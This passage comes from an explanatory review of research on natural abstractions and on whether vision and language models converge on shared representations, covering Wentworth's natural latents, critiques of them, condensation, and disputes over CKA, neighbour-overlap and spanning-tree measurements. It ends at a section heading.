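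The guarantee weakens as the number of separate observations increases, and it would be poor for 2,000 tosses treated one by one. Wentworth and Lorell recommend grouping observations into a few large chunks.

### When there is no natural latent

Two parts of the world have an exact natural latent only if some quantity can be determined with certainty from either part alone and the parts are otherwise unrelated. Many related things do not meet this condition. For example, two rain sensors on the same roof might each read "wet" on half of all days and agree on nine days out of ten. Since every combination of readings sometimes occurs, the only variable that can be determined with certainty from either sensor alone is a constant, which cannot explain why the sensors usually agree.

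Approximate candidates do not do well either.

| Latent variable | Mediation error (bits) | Redundancy error (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| A constant | 0.53 | 0 |
| The first sensor's reading | 0 | 0.47 |
| Whether it rained, if each sensor errs independently on about one day in 19 | 0 | 0.30 |

Suppose Alice explains the two sensors' readings by whether it rained, and Bob explains them by what the first sensor read. They predict the same readings, but Alice cannot reliably infer from Bob's variable whether it rained. Rain is an ordinary concept, yet it is not a natural latent of these two observations. If each of two neighbouring roofs had fifty such sensors, the majority reading on either roof would almost always be right, and rain would be very close to a natural latent. Whether a concept counts as natural therefore depends on which observations we consider.

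### Readable internals and a target

People care about trees, cars and other people, not about arrangements of atoms. Anyone who wants to tell an AI what to aim for therefore has to connect human concepts with whatever the AI uses to model the world. Wentworth hopes that natural abstractions will provide the connection.

A theory of natural abstractions would help researchers interpret a network's internals. At present they look for patterns in its activity and then guess what these stand for. With such a theory, they would know in advance which variables the environment contains and could look for those. Wentworth's eventual goal is an algorithm that takes in any environment and lists its abstractions in a standard form, "like a thermometer for abstractions".

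The other benefit would be that the AI's planning could be aimed at something inside the model. If we were especially lucky, human values would themselves be a natural abstraction, though Wentworth is less confident of this than he is that the things people value are natural abstractions.

The theorem supports this hope. If Alice is a person and Bob an AI, any concept of hers that is a natural latent can be computed from the AI's variables, as long as those satisfy mediation. But the theorem assumes that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about the matter in question, though they may disagree about other things. A person and a much more capable AI could meet this condition for familiar matters, such as whether a chair will hold someone's weight. The theorem guarantees nothing where the AI predicts better than people do, which is where people would most need to understand the AI.

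### The critique and the replies

Chan, Lang and Jenner's review appeared two years before *Natural Latents*. They considered abstraction an important subject for alignment, but found that the existing theorems supported the main claims much less than readers might think. Wentworth accepted much of their assessment.

Wentworth most readily accepted the objection that information theory ignores how hard it is to use information. An encrypted message contains all the information in the original, so information theory treats the two as equivalent, even though an eavesdropper could not in practice read the encrypted one. If an AI's concepts were a scrambled version of ours, they would be no help to anyone trying to inspect it. Wentworth agreed entirely and said that this problem had become his main line of work. *Natural Latents* does not solve it, because the paper shows that Alice's variable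 is *some* function of Bob's, but not that anyone could compute that function.

They also objected that the definitions depend on how we divide the world into variables. For example, physicists sometimes describe two particles on a line by their positions, and sometimes by their midpoint and the gap between them. Suppose the midpoint is at either +10 or −10, and the gap is small and independent of the midpoint. We can tell which side the particles are on from either position, so that information is redundant in the first description. It is not redundant in the second, because we can tell the side only from the midpoint.

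Wentworth replied that the universe comes with a preferred division, because things interact only with what is near them. Re-describing each small region separately does not change the natural abstractions, and a learner would not find variables that mix distant regions in its sensory input. The critics were not convinced, because it is perfectly reasonable to describe many particles by their common centre and their distances from it, and that description involves all the particles at once. Wentworth's reply seems strong for trees and gears, but it is harder to apply to prices, laws or friendships, which are not located in any one region. *Natural Latents* leaves the question open by assuming that Alice and Bob have already agreed on a division.

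The earlier theorems also covered only the information that survives over an unlimited distance, whereas most useful concepts matter within a limited range. A gear's speed, for example, matters to someone standing a few feet away but is irrelevant in another galaxy. Wentworth conceded this too, and later found the finite case harder than he had expected. *Natural Latents* handles that case directly, with proofs for two observations and explicit error terms.

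Chan, Lang and Jenner also found no theorem showing that training or evolution leads learners to natural abstractions, that these abstractions are discrete, or that they involve only a few variables. Wentworth had called the last claim "basically proven", but later admitted that he had been overexcited. He also told them that the proof of another result, which would have made abstractions easier to compute, was wrong, and that he thought the result itself was 80% likely to be false.

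The critics also worried that the project had produced no major experiments in almost two years, even though Wentworth calls its hypothesis empirical. He answered that he had run some small experiments on networks that recognise handwritten digits, and that he was trying to find the right theory quickly rather than build a defensible case. This is a fair way to do early research, but it gives outsiders little reason to become more confident in the hypothesis. The project is also small, with an estimated one to ten full-time-equivalent researchers, according to the *Natural abstractions* entry in a directory of AI safety research.

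### Notebooks at an information desk

A natural latent is a single variable, but people have many concepts, some more general than others. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation deals with whole systems of concepts. *Condensation* (Demski, 2025) explains the theory using the example of an information desk. Visitors arrive with one or more questions, and the clerk fetches every notebook whose label includes any of those questions. A good set of notebooks minimizes the total amount of text fetched.

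Suppose answering questions about fluids and about animal populations takes ten separate pages for each topic, plus the same five pages on differential equations for both.

| Arrangement | Pages fetched for one subject | Pages fetched for both |
|---|---|---|
| Everything in one notebook | 25 | 25 |
| Two notebooks, each with its own copy of the equations | 15 | 30 |
| Three notebooks, with the equations in one of their own | 15 | 25 |

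The last arrangement is never worse than the others, and it separates out a general concept. Ordinary compression might not, because it minimizes only the total length of the record, and one may have to unpack the whole record to answer any question.

In the formal version, questions become variables, notebooks become latent variables, and length becomes entropy, the measure of uncertainty in bits. For a series of coin tosses, the clerk fetches the same notebook for every question, and it holds the coin's bias. Other notebooks hold the details of single tosses, which natural latents leave out. Eisenstat proves that any two nearly optimal arrangements contain approximately equivalent variables, so two people who have each organised the same material well can translate between their concepts.

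This partly answers the complaint that the earlier mathematics defined only a single, undivided body of shared information. But the score doesn't include the clerk's mental effort, so a notebook in an almost unbreakable code would score as well as a plain one, and the problem of usable encodings remains. The result also assumes that people start with the same questions. Demski suggests treating the starting variables as questions that interest us. A learner with other interests might organise the same world differently, which is close to what defenders of the convergent abstraction hypothesis expect.

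### Variables instead of distances

Wentworth and Lorell cite Huh and colleagues' results as evidence that modern networks largely share their internal representations. But the Platonic representation hypothesis is about distances between inputs, while the natural abstraction hypothesis is about the variables that explain why parts of the world are correlated.

Models can represent the same variables but have different kernels. Suppose two networks each represent the temperature and pressure of a gas along separate axes, but one stretches the temperature axis tenfold. Both variables are easy to read in either network, yet the networks' nearest neighbours may differ a good deal. Even if the kernels were identical, we could not tell from them which directions in a network correspond to temperature and pressure, or whether any direction corresponds to a concept that people would recognise. Someone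 who wants to target a concept inside the model needs that information.

The two hypotheses could also fit together. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem assumes two agents who already agree on the statistics of what they observe, and capable networks would come closer to meeting that assumption if they do approach the same statistics. The fit is imperfect because a vision model and a language model observe different things. A more direct test would be to train different networks on some part of the world with a known natural latent and check whether each represents that variable in a form people can read.

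## The case that convergence comes from shared data, purposes and learners

Huh and colleagues and Wentworth both attribute agreement between learners to the world they learn about. But today's models also have other things in common. They learn from pictures and texts that people made, developers train them for similar tasks, and most are networks of a few related designs. Several writers accept that models converge but think these shared conditions explain it. If so, we cannot infer from agreement between models where the world's own divisions lie.

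### Two records of one dog

Ramidi and Scharp use an example to explain why a vision model and a language model end up with similar structure. Two people look at a dog. One photographs it and the other describes it in words. The photograph ends up in the vision model's training data and the description in the language model's. The dog helped cause both records, but each record also depended on a person, who noticed the dog and perhaps ignored the drain cover beside it.

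When things occur together in people's experience, the words for them tend to occur together in what people say and write. Ramidi and Scharp take this point from Søgaard, who gives the example that someone talking about a hiking trip will probably use words like "mountain", "trail" and "camping". Pixels in photographs and sounds in recordings have patterns for the same reason. Models encode these patterns, and the patterns match because creatures with the same kind of experience made all the data.

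In the formal argument for the Platonic hypothesis, every word or picture records an event. Ramidi and Scharp object that much writing records no event, and that the framework cannot describe their dragon example because there are no dragons to observe. Their own account can explain the example, because people both tell stories about dragons and paint them, usually with scales and wings, so the patterns in the stories and paintings match. A word doesn't have to refer to anything as long as it belongs to a system of representations that people made in this way.

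Models may also agree about "warm" because the people who wrote their training texts have similar bodies. The water in Locke's bowl exists, but whether it feels warm depends on the hand, and a creature that lived at 5°C might call the same water scalding.

These examples refute the claim that all shared structure mirrors fundamental reality. They are much weaker evidence against the modest reading of the hypothesis, that models approach the statistics behind their data, because telling a story about a dragon is also an event that produces data. Ramidi and Scharp's account also begins with patterns in the world, so the disagreement is partly about how people change those patterns when they produce the data.

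People leave things out of the data they record. Ordinary cameras record only wavelengths from about 380 to 780 nanometres, the range human eyes can see, and image compression discards details that people rarely notice. Omissions like these limit what a model can learn, but what it does learn may still be true. However, selection can also create patterns. In an invented example, people record every moment when a shark is near swimmers but only one in fifty of all other moments at the beach.

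| What is in view | Moments at the beach | Moments in the records |
|---|---|---|
| A shark and swimmers | 50 | 50 |
| A shark only | 50 | 1 |
| Swimmers only | 4,950 | 99 |
| Neither | 4,950 | 99 |

At the beach, a shark is present in 1% of the moments with swimmers and 1% of those without, so the two are unrelated. Among recorded moments, a shark is present in 34% of those with swimmers and 1% of those without. If people choose what to photograph and what to write about in the same way, a vision model and a language model will both learn an association between sharks and swimmers that exists in their data but not at the beach.

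Ramidi and Scharp also suggest that the human brain may be a common source. In blind people, the visual cortex processes touch, including Braille, and in deaf people, auditory regions respond to visual stimuli. If the brain organises all kinds of input in much the same way, the texts and pictures people produce could reflect that organisation. This is speculative, and some evidence in their survey suggests that human descriptions depend on more than how the brain organises input. For example, a program given only the chemical features of molecules could predict which words people would use for their smells, with scores of 0.7 to 0.8, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

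### Relations and family resemblances

*Reality and Practice*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, accepts the measurements and the use of kernels but rejects the philosophy that Huh and colleagues attach to them. Kernels and PMI describe only relations within the data, so the mathematics does not require Platonic ideal objects behind the data.

*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) draws its alternative from the later work of the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who held that meaning is use and rejected the idea that words generally work by picturing things. He described speaking as a set of "language-games", activities in which an utterance counts as a move only because people share ways of carrying on the activity. In one of his examples, a builder calls "Slab!" and an assistant brings one. Understanding the word means knowing what to do with it in that routine.

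Wittgenstein also argued that the members of a category may have no feature in common. Some games involve winning, some involve skill, and some are played alone. They belong together because of what *Wittgenstein's Family Resemblance Clustering Algorithm* (2026) describes as a network of partial overlaps. A kernel can represent such a family. Suppose three games are described by four possible features, with the vectors (1, 1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The second game has a similarity of 1 to each of the others, while the first and third have a similarity of 0 to each other. The second game links the other two, although no feature is common to all three.

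According to *Reality and Practice*, categories are useful compressions held together by family resemblance, and human practice under physical constraints connects vision with language. People photograph and write about chairs because they sit on them, and a chair has to bear a person's weight. Since practices change, the geometry that models share is a snapshot of practices at a particular time. Clouds haven't changed since 1950, but the word "cloud" now often occurs near "server" and "storage", so a language model trained on recent text would place it differently from one trained on text from 1950.

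The argument shows that the mathematics does not imply Platonism. Platonism could still be true, since a hypothesis can be the best explanation of a result without following from it. Kernels also fit natural kinds as well as they fit family resemblance, since they can represent gold as easily as games. And the phrase "under physical constraint" is a large concession to the other side, because physical constraints may largely settle which things count as liquids, though they do little to settle which plants count as weeds.

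A similar dispute appears in a forum discussion, *Wittgenstein's Language Games and the Critique of the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*. A defender of natural abstractions replies that the hypothesis is about concepts, not words, and that one word can point to different concepts in different contexts. Another participant answers on Wittgenstein's behalf that which concepts people use also depends on which features of the world they use. In other words, even if the world supplies a stock of possible concepts, human purposes may do much to determine which ones people use.

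*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* uses "relational" more narrowly, to refer to which inputs are related rather than how far apart they are. It found robust agreement between vision and language models about which inputs are related, both among close neighbours and across the whole collection, but much weaker agreement about exact distances. The weaker agreement is awkward for both sides, because the kernel in the contrastive argument consists of exact similarities, and *Reality and Practice* adopts that formalism.

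Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *The Wittgensteinian Representation Hypothesis*, propose that all models converge towards language. They take their motto from Wittgenstein's early work, which treated language as a picture of reality. They compared 58 models of text, photographs and point clouds, which describe objects as sets of points in space. Starting from a photograph and its caption, they found the caption's nearest neighbours in a language model, then checked whether the original photograph was a near neighbour of those captions' photographs in a vision model. This worked slightly more often (0.577) than starting in the vision model and returning through the language model (0.566). For point clouds and language, the corresponding figures were 0.628 and 0.598.

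Zhang and colleagues infer that other models are moving towards language, but their score does not measure movement. In their synthetic experiments, packing one set of points more tightly than the other was enough to produce a gap. The gap also did not vary with model size, whereas one might expect larger models to be closer to the endpoint. The result is compatible with their hypothesis but supports it only weakly.

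### Sharks, dolphins and squid

The *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* attributes convergence to everything that shapes a learner, including the pressures on it and its internal design. Sharks and dolphins share a body shape that suits fast swimming, but that shape also depends on having a spine, which evolved only once. Squid hunt in the same water without a spine and look entirely different. Biologists call this dependence contingency, and according to the post, concepts should be contingent in the same way. Learners should agree if they have similar data, face similar pressures, have similar goals and have few good solutions available.

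The post describes compression as one of the strongest pressures, because computing uses energy, which every physical learner has in limited supply. Describing an apple atom by atom would take about 10²⁵ numbers, but its position and momentum are often enough to predict what it will do. Similarly, someone who knows that 3 + 2 = 5 doesn't need separate facts about sheep and coins. The post therefore predicts that animal brains, vision models and even video compression programs will share the concept of a body in space.

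Other concepts need more in common. The post imagines aliens arriving on Earth and predicts what they would share with us.

| What the aliens share with people | Concepts they should also share |
|---|---|
| The same physics | Arithmetic, geometry, approximate objects, causal structure |
| Also a similar scale (about a metre, a second and a kilogram) and similar surroundings | Solids, liquids, containers, paths, tools, obstacles, markets |
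| Also the study of Earth, or training on human data | Apples, chairs, money, smiles, promises |

Sensors matter as well, since an animal that relies on smell or sonar will form some concepts that a sighted one does not.

According to the post, natural latents are one important source of convergence, but they do not settle which concepts a given learner will use or how well those concepts survive a change in design or training. Agreement that is reliable in one setting can therefore break in another. Image classifiers mostly agree with people about ordinary photographs, but tiny deliberate changes to an image can make them disagree. The post reports that the match with human vision improves greatly when classifiers have to give consistent answers at several resolutions. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) found that design predicted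 similarity, as measured by CKA, better than the source of the data did, although neighbour overlap did not separate the designs.

A reader of the post who works with the natural abstraction hypothesis replied that the relevant pressures, to predict well and to use time and space efficiently, are "~ universal" among learners. The reader conceded that the hypothesis would be too weak to be interesting if agents had to share more than these pressures. They also expected agents with different senses to converge on many of the same concepts, and complained that the post did not explain how features of the world differ from the concepts used by learners under similar pressures.

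The complaint has some force. Wings evolved several times because of how air behaves, so their resemblance is evidence about air. Similarly, if learners converge on a concept under known pressures, that concept can be evidence about the world.

However, the two universal pressures do not determine much until we specify what the learner must predict and how much time and energy its computations take. A bat hunting moths and a person reading a newspaper both need to predict well, but about different things. An operation that takes a brain little time or energy may also take a computer a lot. Two learners could therefore face the same general pressures and still end up with different concepts.

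In another exchange under the post, one reader pointed out that colours that lie close together when described by their red, green and blue components may be scattered when described by hue, saturation and lightness. So learners might group things alike only because they measure similarity in the same way. A defender of natural abstractions answered that information theory does not need a measure of similarity. If points come from two sources and someone smoothly distorts the plot until no clusters are visible, the shortest description of the points will still include two sources. This answers the point about distances, but it still leaves a choice of which variables to start from, which was Chan, Lang and Jenner's objection to Wentworth's earlier theorems.

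### What an observer can handle

Even a learner that had never met a human would need some way of observing the world, and *An Ontology of Representations* argues that every way of observing favours some scale. A thermometer takes a little heat from the bath it measures, and a telescope intercepts light from a star. An observer learns through interactions like these, so its data reflect the scale at which it can interact with the world.

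Theories influence the data too. When physicists built the Large Hadron Collider, they already had a theory that predicted the Higgs boson and suggested where to look for it. The essay argues that even training on everything, including satellite images, medical scans and protein structures, gives wider coverage of the world as people measure it, which may still differ from the world as it is.

The essay also argues that there may be no single model of reality to converge on. Ray optics treats light as travelling along lines. Where many rays bunch together, as in the bright curve at the bottom of a cup, it predicts infinite brightness. Wave optics gives a finite brightness with fine fringes, but physicists need special mathematics to describe the pattern. The essay presents this as one of many signs that physics may be a patchwork of theories, each suited to its own scale. A learner that moved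 to a new scale might then need new concepts rather than more precise versions of its old ones. Whether physics will remain a patchwork is an open question, and the essay acknowledges that its case is not a refutation.

The essay's most direct challenge to natural abstractions concerns Wentworth's favourite example, a gas. The entropy of a gas depends on how many microscopic arrangements fit its large-scale description. Positions and speeds vary continuously, so one has to divide them into cells before counting the arrangements. The essay argues that physics does not dictate the cells, and that the large-scale variables therefore depend on the observer's choice.

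This particular argument is weaker than it looks. If a container has volume *V* and each cell has volume *v*, one molecule has *V*/*v* possible positions and *N* molecules have (*V*/*v*)ᴺ. The logarithm of that number is

*N* ln(*V*/*v*).

When the volume doubles, this grows by *N* ln 2 whatever the cell size. An arbitrary choice of cell size therefore changes the entropy but not the differences in entropy that experiments measure.

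The choice of which things to count as the same matters more. Suppose a partition separates two gases whose molecules are identical except for a slight difference in mass. Someone whose instruments can detect the difference will say that entropy increases when the partition is removed and the gases mix. Someone who can't detect it will say that nothing has changed, and will make no mistakes about anything they can measure. Each description suits an observer with certain instruments, and neither is arbitrary. This supports a moderate version of the essay's conclusion, in which there may be a best set of concepts for each scale and set of instruments but no single best set for every observer.

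The essay concludes that networks converge towards a "basin" shaped by the human scale and origin of their data and by the tendencies they share as learners. It suggests that models trained only on quantum simulations, the distribution of galaxies or protein folding might end up in other basins, with concepts that have no counterpart in ours. This is a conjecture, and its importance depends on how different those concepts would be.

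### Changing what the learners share

All these views predict that models trained on the internet will converge, so observing that convergence doesn't favor any one of them. They make different predictions about learners that don't share some of these conditions.

| Change | If the world explains the agreement | If shared conditions explain it |
|---|---|---|
| One model learns from data that people neither made nor selected | Agreement returns with enough data and capacity | Agreement persists for objects and geometry but fails for chairs and money |
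| Two models learn from texts written under different customs | Their similarities differ mainly where the world itself differed | Their similarities also differ where only the customs did |
| Researchers compare real and imaginary animals that are equally common in texts and pictures | Models agree better about the real ones | Models agree about equally well on both |

The left-hand predictions in the table are simplified. Only a strong reading of the Platonic hypothesis implies that models will agree better about real animals. Wentworth allows that a learner may lack a concept until it has seen a few examples. A fairer test of his view would therefore count how many examples an outsider needs to learn "chair" or "money". If these concepts depend heavily on human practice, the outsider should need many more examples for them than for "solid" or "container".

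*How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure* (2026) also predicts that if models learn relationships, they should not agree on the distances between unrelated concepts, because nothing fixes those distances. They should agree closely on the distances between concepts that are far apart but related, for instance by analogy, once a method can separate these pairs from unrelated ones. The Platonic hypothesis in its ideal form instead predicts agreement on all distances.

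Ramidi and Scharp propose testing models in a simulated world, where researchers would know the underlying variables and could generate images, sounds and texts from them. Researchers could then add noise to one type of data, or remove part of it, and see when agreement breaks down. They could also compare models trained on material from very different languages and cultures, or compare models with the brains of other primates. One study in Ramidi and Scharp's survey found similar patterns in recordings from people and macaques looking at the same 92 images. The two species' similar visual systems might explain this, but human culture cannot.

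Appeals to shared conditions risk explaining any result after the fact, since one can always find some pressure that two models shared and another that they did not. Proponents of the convergent abstraction hypothesis therefore need to specify in advance which changes in conditions will stop models from sharing which concepts. The hypothesis's table of alien concepts is a start on this. The hypothesis also implies that greater ability alone does not guarantee agreement. If developers made two models more capable by training them under increasingly different pressures, the models' concepts could drift apart, whereas Huh and colleagues expect models that are competent at many tasks to become more alike.

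## How much convergence the measurements show

All these explanations assume that models converge. Researchers' estimates of how much models agree, and of whether agreement grows as models improve, depend on the score, the number of inputs and the layers they compare. In 2026 four groups re-examined the match between vision and language models that Huh and colleagues had reported. All four started from the same 1,024 Wikipedia pictures and captions and used many of the same models, but they drew different conclusions.

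### Two scores and their chance levels

If *N*_A(*i*) and *N*_B(*i*) are the sets of the *k* inputs closest to input *i* in two models, their neighbour overlap across *n* inputs is

(1/*n*) Σᵢ |*N*_A(*i*) ∩ *N*_B(*i*)| / *k*,

which is the average share of neighbours that the models have in common. If the models are unrelated, model B in effect picks *k* of the other *n* − 1 inputs at random. Any neighbour in model A then has a chance of *k*/(*n* − 1) of being among them, so this is also the average score. For ten neighbours among 1,024 inputs it is just under 0.01, whatever the size of the models.

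CKA compares whole kernels. One subtracts a model's average vector from all its vectors, computes the kernel from the results, and does the same for the other model. This gives two tables, *K̄*_A and *K̄*_B. CKA treats each table as one long list of numbers and takes the cosine between the lists:

CKA = Σ *K̄*_A(*i*, *j*) *K̄*_B(*i*, *j*) / √( Σ *K̄*_A(*i*, *j*)² · Σ *K̄*_B(*i*, *j*)² ).

The sums run over all pairs of inputs, including each input paired with itself.

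In the earlier example of two dogs and a truck, models A and C, which represent the second dog differently, have a CKA of 0.78. This shows less similarity than it seems to, because CKA still averages 0.53 across all possible ways of pairing A's photographs with C's.

The chance level of CKA depends on the models as well as the number of inputs. In a space with many dimensions, unrelated vectors are nearly at right angles, so each vector is very similar to itself but has a similarity close to zero with the others. The kernel of a very wide model can therefore have large numbers down its diagonal and little elsewhere, and two such kernels match even if the models are unrelated. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that the chance level grows roughly as *d*/*n*, where *d* is the width of the representation, as long as *d* is small compared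 with *n*. With 1,024 inputs, two models that output pure noise would score about 0.16 with 192 numbers per input and about 0.89 with 8,192. Real representations have lower chance levels because they vary mainly in far fewer directions than they have numbers.

Depth inflates the scores too, because researchers usually report the highest score among all pairs of layers. Deeper models have more pairs, and so more chances of a high score by luck. When Gröger and colleagues filled the layers with random numbers, the highest CKA was clearly larger for models with 128 layers than for models with two. Larger models tend to be wider and deeper, so their raw CKA would rise with size even if their representations were not converging.

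### Shuffling the captions

To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues pair each picture with a random caption, recompute the score for all pairs of layers and keep the highest, exactly as in the real comparison. They repeat this many times and find the level *t* that only 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. The calibrated score is

(*s* − *t*) / (1 − *t*),

where *s* is the real score, or zero if *s* is below *t*. Suppose a small model scores 0.40 with a threshold of 0.30, and a large one scores 0.50 with a threshold of 0.45. Their calibrated scores are 0.14 and 0.09, so the large model matches better before the correction and worse after it.

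They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models on the 1,024 Wikipedia items, then calculated how closely each score followed the language model's ability.

| Score | What it compares | Correlation with ability, raw | After calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | Whole kernels | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | All positions, after the best rotation | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap | Which inputs are nearest | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |
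| CKNNA | Kernels, but only among shared neighbours | about 0.87 | about 0.87 |

Although a correlation of 0.45 is positive, the calibrated CKA showed no systematic increase with model size. These correlations measure how regularly a score rises, not how much, so Huh and colleagues could call their CKA trend very weak even though its raw correlation is high. A version of CKA that counts only short distances also showed no agreement after calibration. The models therefore match in which inputs are neighbours, but not in how close those neighbours are.

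Gröger and colleagues therefore propose the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, that capable networks converge to shared local neighbourhood relationships. The name refers to Aristotle's discussion of relations in his *Categories*. The hypothesis is weaker than the Platonic one, because models that agree on all distances must agree on neighbours, but models can agree on neighbours without agreeing on all distances. They found the same pattern between language models and video models, provided the video models were large enough.

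Calibration by shuffling rules out only matches that would arise between unrelated representations. A stricter comparison would use untrained networks, which can already share some structure.

### When the correction removes the trend

Shi and colleagues accept the result for neighbour overlap but doubt that calibration has shown the CKA trend to be an illusion. In the invented example above, the large model's score of 0.50 comes from its best-matching pair of layers. Its threshold of 0.45 may come from a different pair, whose representations vary in many directions and so have unusually high chance similarity. The correction would then lower the model's score because of layers that did not produce it. Neighbour overlap avoids this because its chance level is the same for every pair of layers.

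They tested the idea on four families of language models, measuring how consistently the highest CKA rose with model size.

| Family | Raw trend | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

In each model family, the threshold tracked the largest chance level among the layer pairs. The trend remained only in Pythia, where the raw score grew faster than that chance level. When Shi and colleagues fixed the layers in advance, at the middle or end of each model, the calibrated CKA trend kept its sign in all four families.

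This is good evidence that the method can remove or even reverse a trend, but it doesn't establish that the models converge globally. The comparison had only three sizes each of LLaMA and OpenLLaMA, and three numbers in random order are ascending one time in six. Shi and colleagues had also predicted that the LLaMA trend would survive if they corrected each pair of layers separately before taking the highest score. It still reversed, so the problem isn't limited to correcting after taking the highest score.

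Even data preparation can affect the results. Huh and colleagues clip extreme values in each representation before scaling it to a standard length. When Shi and colleagues skipped the clipping, the trends at the middle layers of BLOOMZ went from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for neighbour overlap. The second reversal is more worrying because both sides treat neighbour overlap as a robust score.

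### Fifteen million pictures

The ten nearest neighbours among 1,024 pictures are the nearest 1% of the collection, but they may not be very near. If the collection has only a few cars, any model that can recognise a car will put them together, so two models will agree because there are few other cars to choose from. Koepke and colleagues therefore added more pictures. In a large collection, two models can make different but reasonable choices. A vision model may match a car with another car in the same pose, while a language model matches its caption with one about the same make of car.

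Koepke and colleagues compared DINOv2, a vision model, with OpenLLaMA, a language model. With 1,024 items, the models shared 13.5% of their ten nearest neighbours and agreed on the single nearest neighbour for 5.8% of the items. With 15 million items, the figures were 0.8% and 0.1%. These are still far above chance, which is less than one in a million for ten neighbours, but they point out that identical representations would agree at any level of detail. Most of the matching nearest neighbours they inspected in the larger collections were near-duplicates their filter had missed, such as a picture cropped a few pixels differently.

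In the larger collections, pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still had overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62, so the score does not collapse for every pair. The agreement between vision and language also stayed stable when the number of neighbours grew with the collection, always covering 1% of it. Among a million items, better language models no longer matched DINOv2 better on the ten nearest neighbours, but they did on the nearest 1%.

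Shi and colleagues object that a fixed number of neighbours covers shorter distances as a collection grows, which explains at least part of the collapse. When they enlarged a set of photographs from 256 to 16,384, the typical overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085, but it stayed nearly level when they increased the number of neighbours in proportion. But Koepke and colleagues base their own argument on the same point about distance. They argue that if agreement fades as the distances shrink, the models share only a rough layout. In the experiment by Shi and colleagues, language models that differed only in their random starting weights lost almost no overlap over the same range of set sizes.

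Koepke and colleagues also looked at 55 language models, including recent ones. When they rated the models by tests of reasoning and general knowledge, the newer ones did not continue the earlier upward trend, which predicted their match with DINOv2 less accurately than a simple average would have. When they rated the models by common-sense completions or by how well the models predicted Wikipedia text, the trend partly continued. Whether agreement is still growing therefore depends on how one measures language model quality. They kept the vision model fixed in each comparison, so the result might also differ if both models improved together.

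To test whether missing information explains the remaining gap, Koepke and colleagues had a language model write descriptions of up to 500 words for photographs from ImageNet. For each pair of models, they then correlated the two models' rankings of all distances. The correlation was about 0.95 for two vision models from the same family and about 0.82 for two from different families. Vision–language pairs reached only 51–58% of the level among vision models, although on CKA they reached 83–92%. Longer descriptions helped at first, but the gains stopped at 100 to 250 words. Even 500 words omit a lot, but if missing information were the main cause of the gap, one would expect the longest descriptions to bring further gains.

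The models agreed best on a few main directions of variation. The correlation between vision and language was 0.75 with only the three strongest directions, and it fell to 0.55 when the researchers included the rest. The weaker directions are not just noise, since other models of the same kind order the inputs consistently along them. Koepke and colleagues describe vision and language models as having overlapping *Umwelten*, the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's word for the perceptual worlds of different species. Some of their figures don't fit a simple division into coarse agreement and fine disagreement. Within single ImageNet categories, vision–language pairs reached 77–85% of the vision level, which is higher than on the overall ranking.

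Neighbour overlap fell when they added several captions for each picture, or several pictures for each caption. A caption's nearest neighbour may then be another caption of the same picture, which has no counterpart among the pictures. Low overlap in such data can therefore reflect unequal numbers of pictures and captions rather than a difference in how the models arrange them.

### Links across the whole collection

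Neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA covers the whole collection and depends on them. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* examines which of these two differences explains why only one measure keeps its trend. Separating them requires a score that covers the whole collection but ignores exact distances.

The new score compares two models' minimum spanning trees. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the smallest total length that connects all the inputs. A tree for *n* inputs has *n* − 1 links, and the score is the share of those links that the two trees have in common. In the trees of both model A and model C, for example, the first dog connects to the second dog, and the second dog connects to the truck. The two models therefore score 1, although they disagree about the second dog's nearest neighbour.

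All 204 pairs of vision and language models shared more links than chance would explain, and the overlap generally grew with model size. The researchers conclude that convergence extends beyond local neighbourhoods. They then gave each shared link or neighbour a weight for how well the two models agreed on its length,

exp( −|log *D*_A − log *D*_B| / τ ),

where *D*_A and *D*_B are the two lengths, after scaling, and a smaller τ is stricter. If one length is 10% greater than the other, the weight is 0.91 for τ = 1, 0.39 for τ = 0.1 and almost nothing for τ = 0.01. At τ = 0.1, 39% of the neighbour score and 35% of the tree score remained.

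Some of that decline is automatic, because a stricter rule lowers the score of every imperfect match. More tellingly, agreement also grew less with model size as the rule became stricter, for both neighbours and trees. Better models are more alike in which things they group together, but not much more alike in how far apart they place them.

The evidence for wider convergence is weaker. Shi and colleagues prove that a minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, because otherwise one could shorten the tree by adding that link and removing a longer one. These links made up about 88% of those that vision and language models shared, which explains why tree overlap and neighbour overlap had a rank correlation of 0.97 across the 204 pairs. The remaining links, which connect separate clusters, also matched more often than chance, but Shi and colleagues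 could not establish that this agreement grows with model size.

### Stronger and weaker agreement

Ordering the kinds of agreement by strength resolves much of the dispute. Shi and colleagues arrange them in a lattice, an ordering in which some items may not be comparable. Exact agreement on any of the first three rows below guarantees agreement on every row beneath it. Agreement on either of the last two rows does not guarantee agreement on the other.

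| What the two models agree on | Where it appears |
|---|---|
| All distances | The ideal form of the Platonic hypothesis |
| All distances, apart from overall scale | CKA |
| The order of all distances, from shortest to longest | The ranking that different contrastive learners share in theory |
| Which inputs are nearest to each input | Neighbour overlap, and the Aristotelian hypothesis |
| Which links form the spanning tree | The claim of wider convergence |

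The Platonic and Aristotelian results do not contradict each other, because the same pair of models can pass a weak test of convergence and fail a strong one. Shi and colleagues conclude that global convergence remains an open question. That seems right, but it leaves the ideal form of the Platonic hypothesis without the support it needs.

Two models' distances might differ in size but still fall in the same order, as they do for the idealised contrastive learners in the proof by Shi and colleagues. The same researchers looked for this pattern in 136 pairs of real vision and language models by fitting the best possible increasing curve from one model's distances to the other's. The curve typically explained only about a tenth of a percent more of the mismatch than a shift and a change of scale did, so most of the remaining mismatch is in the order of the distances as well as their size.

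### Translation without a dictionary

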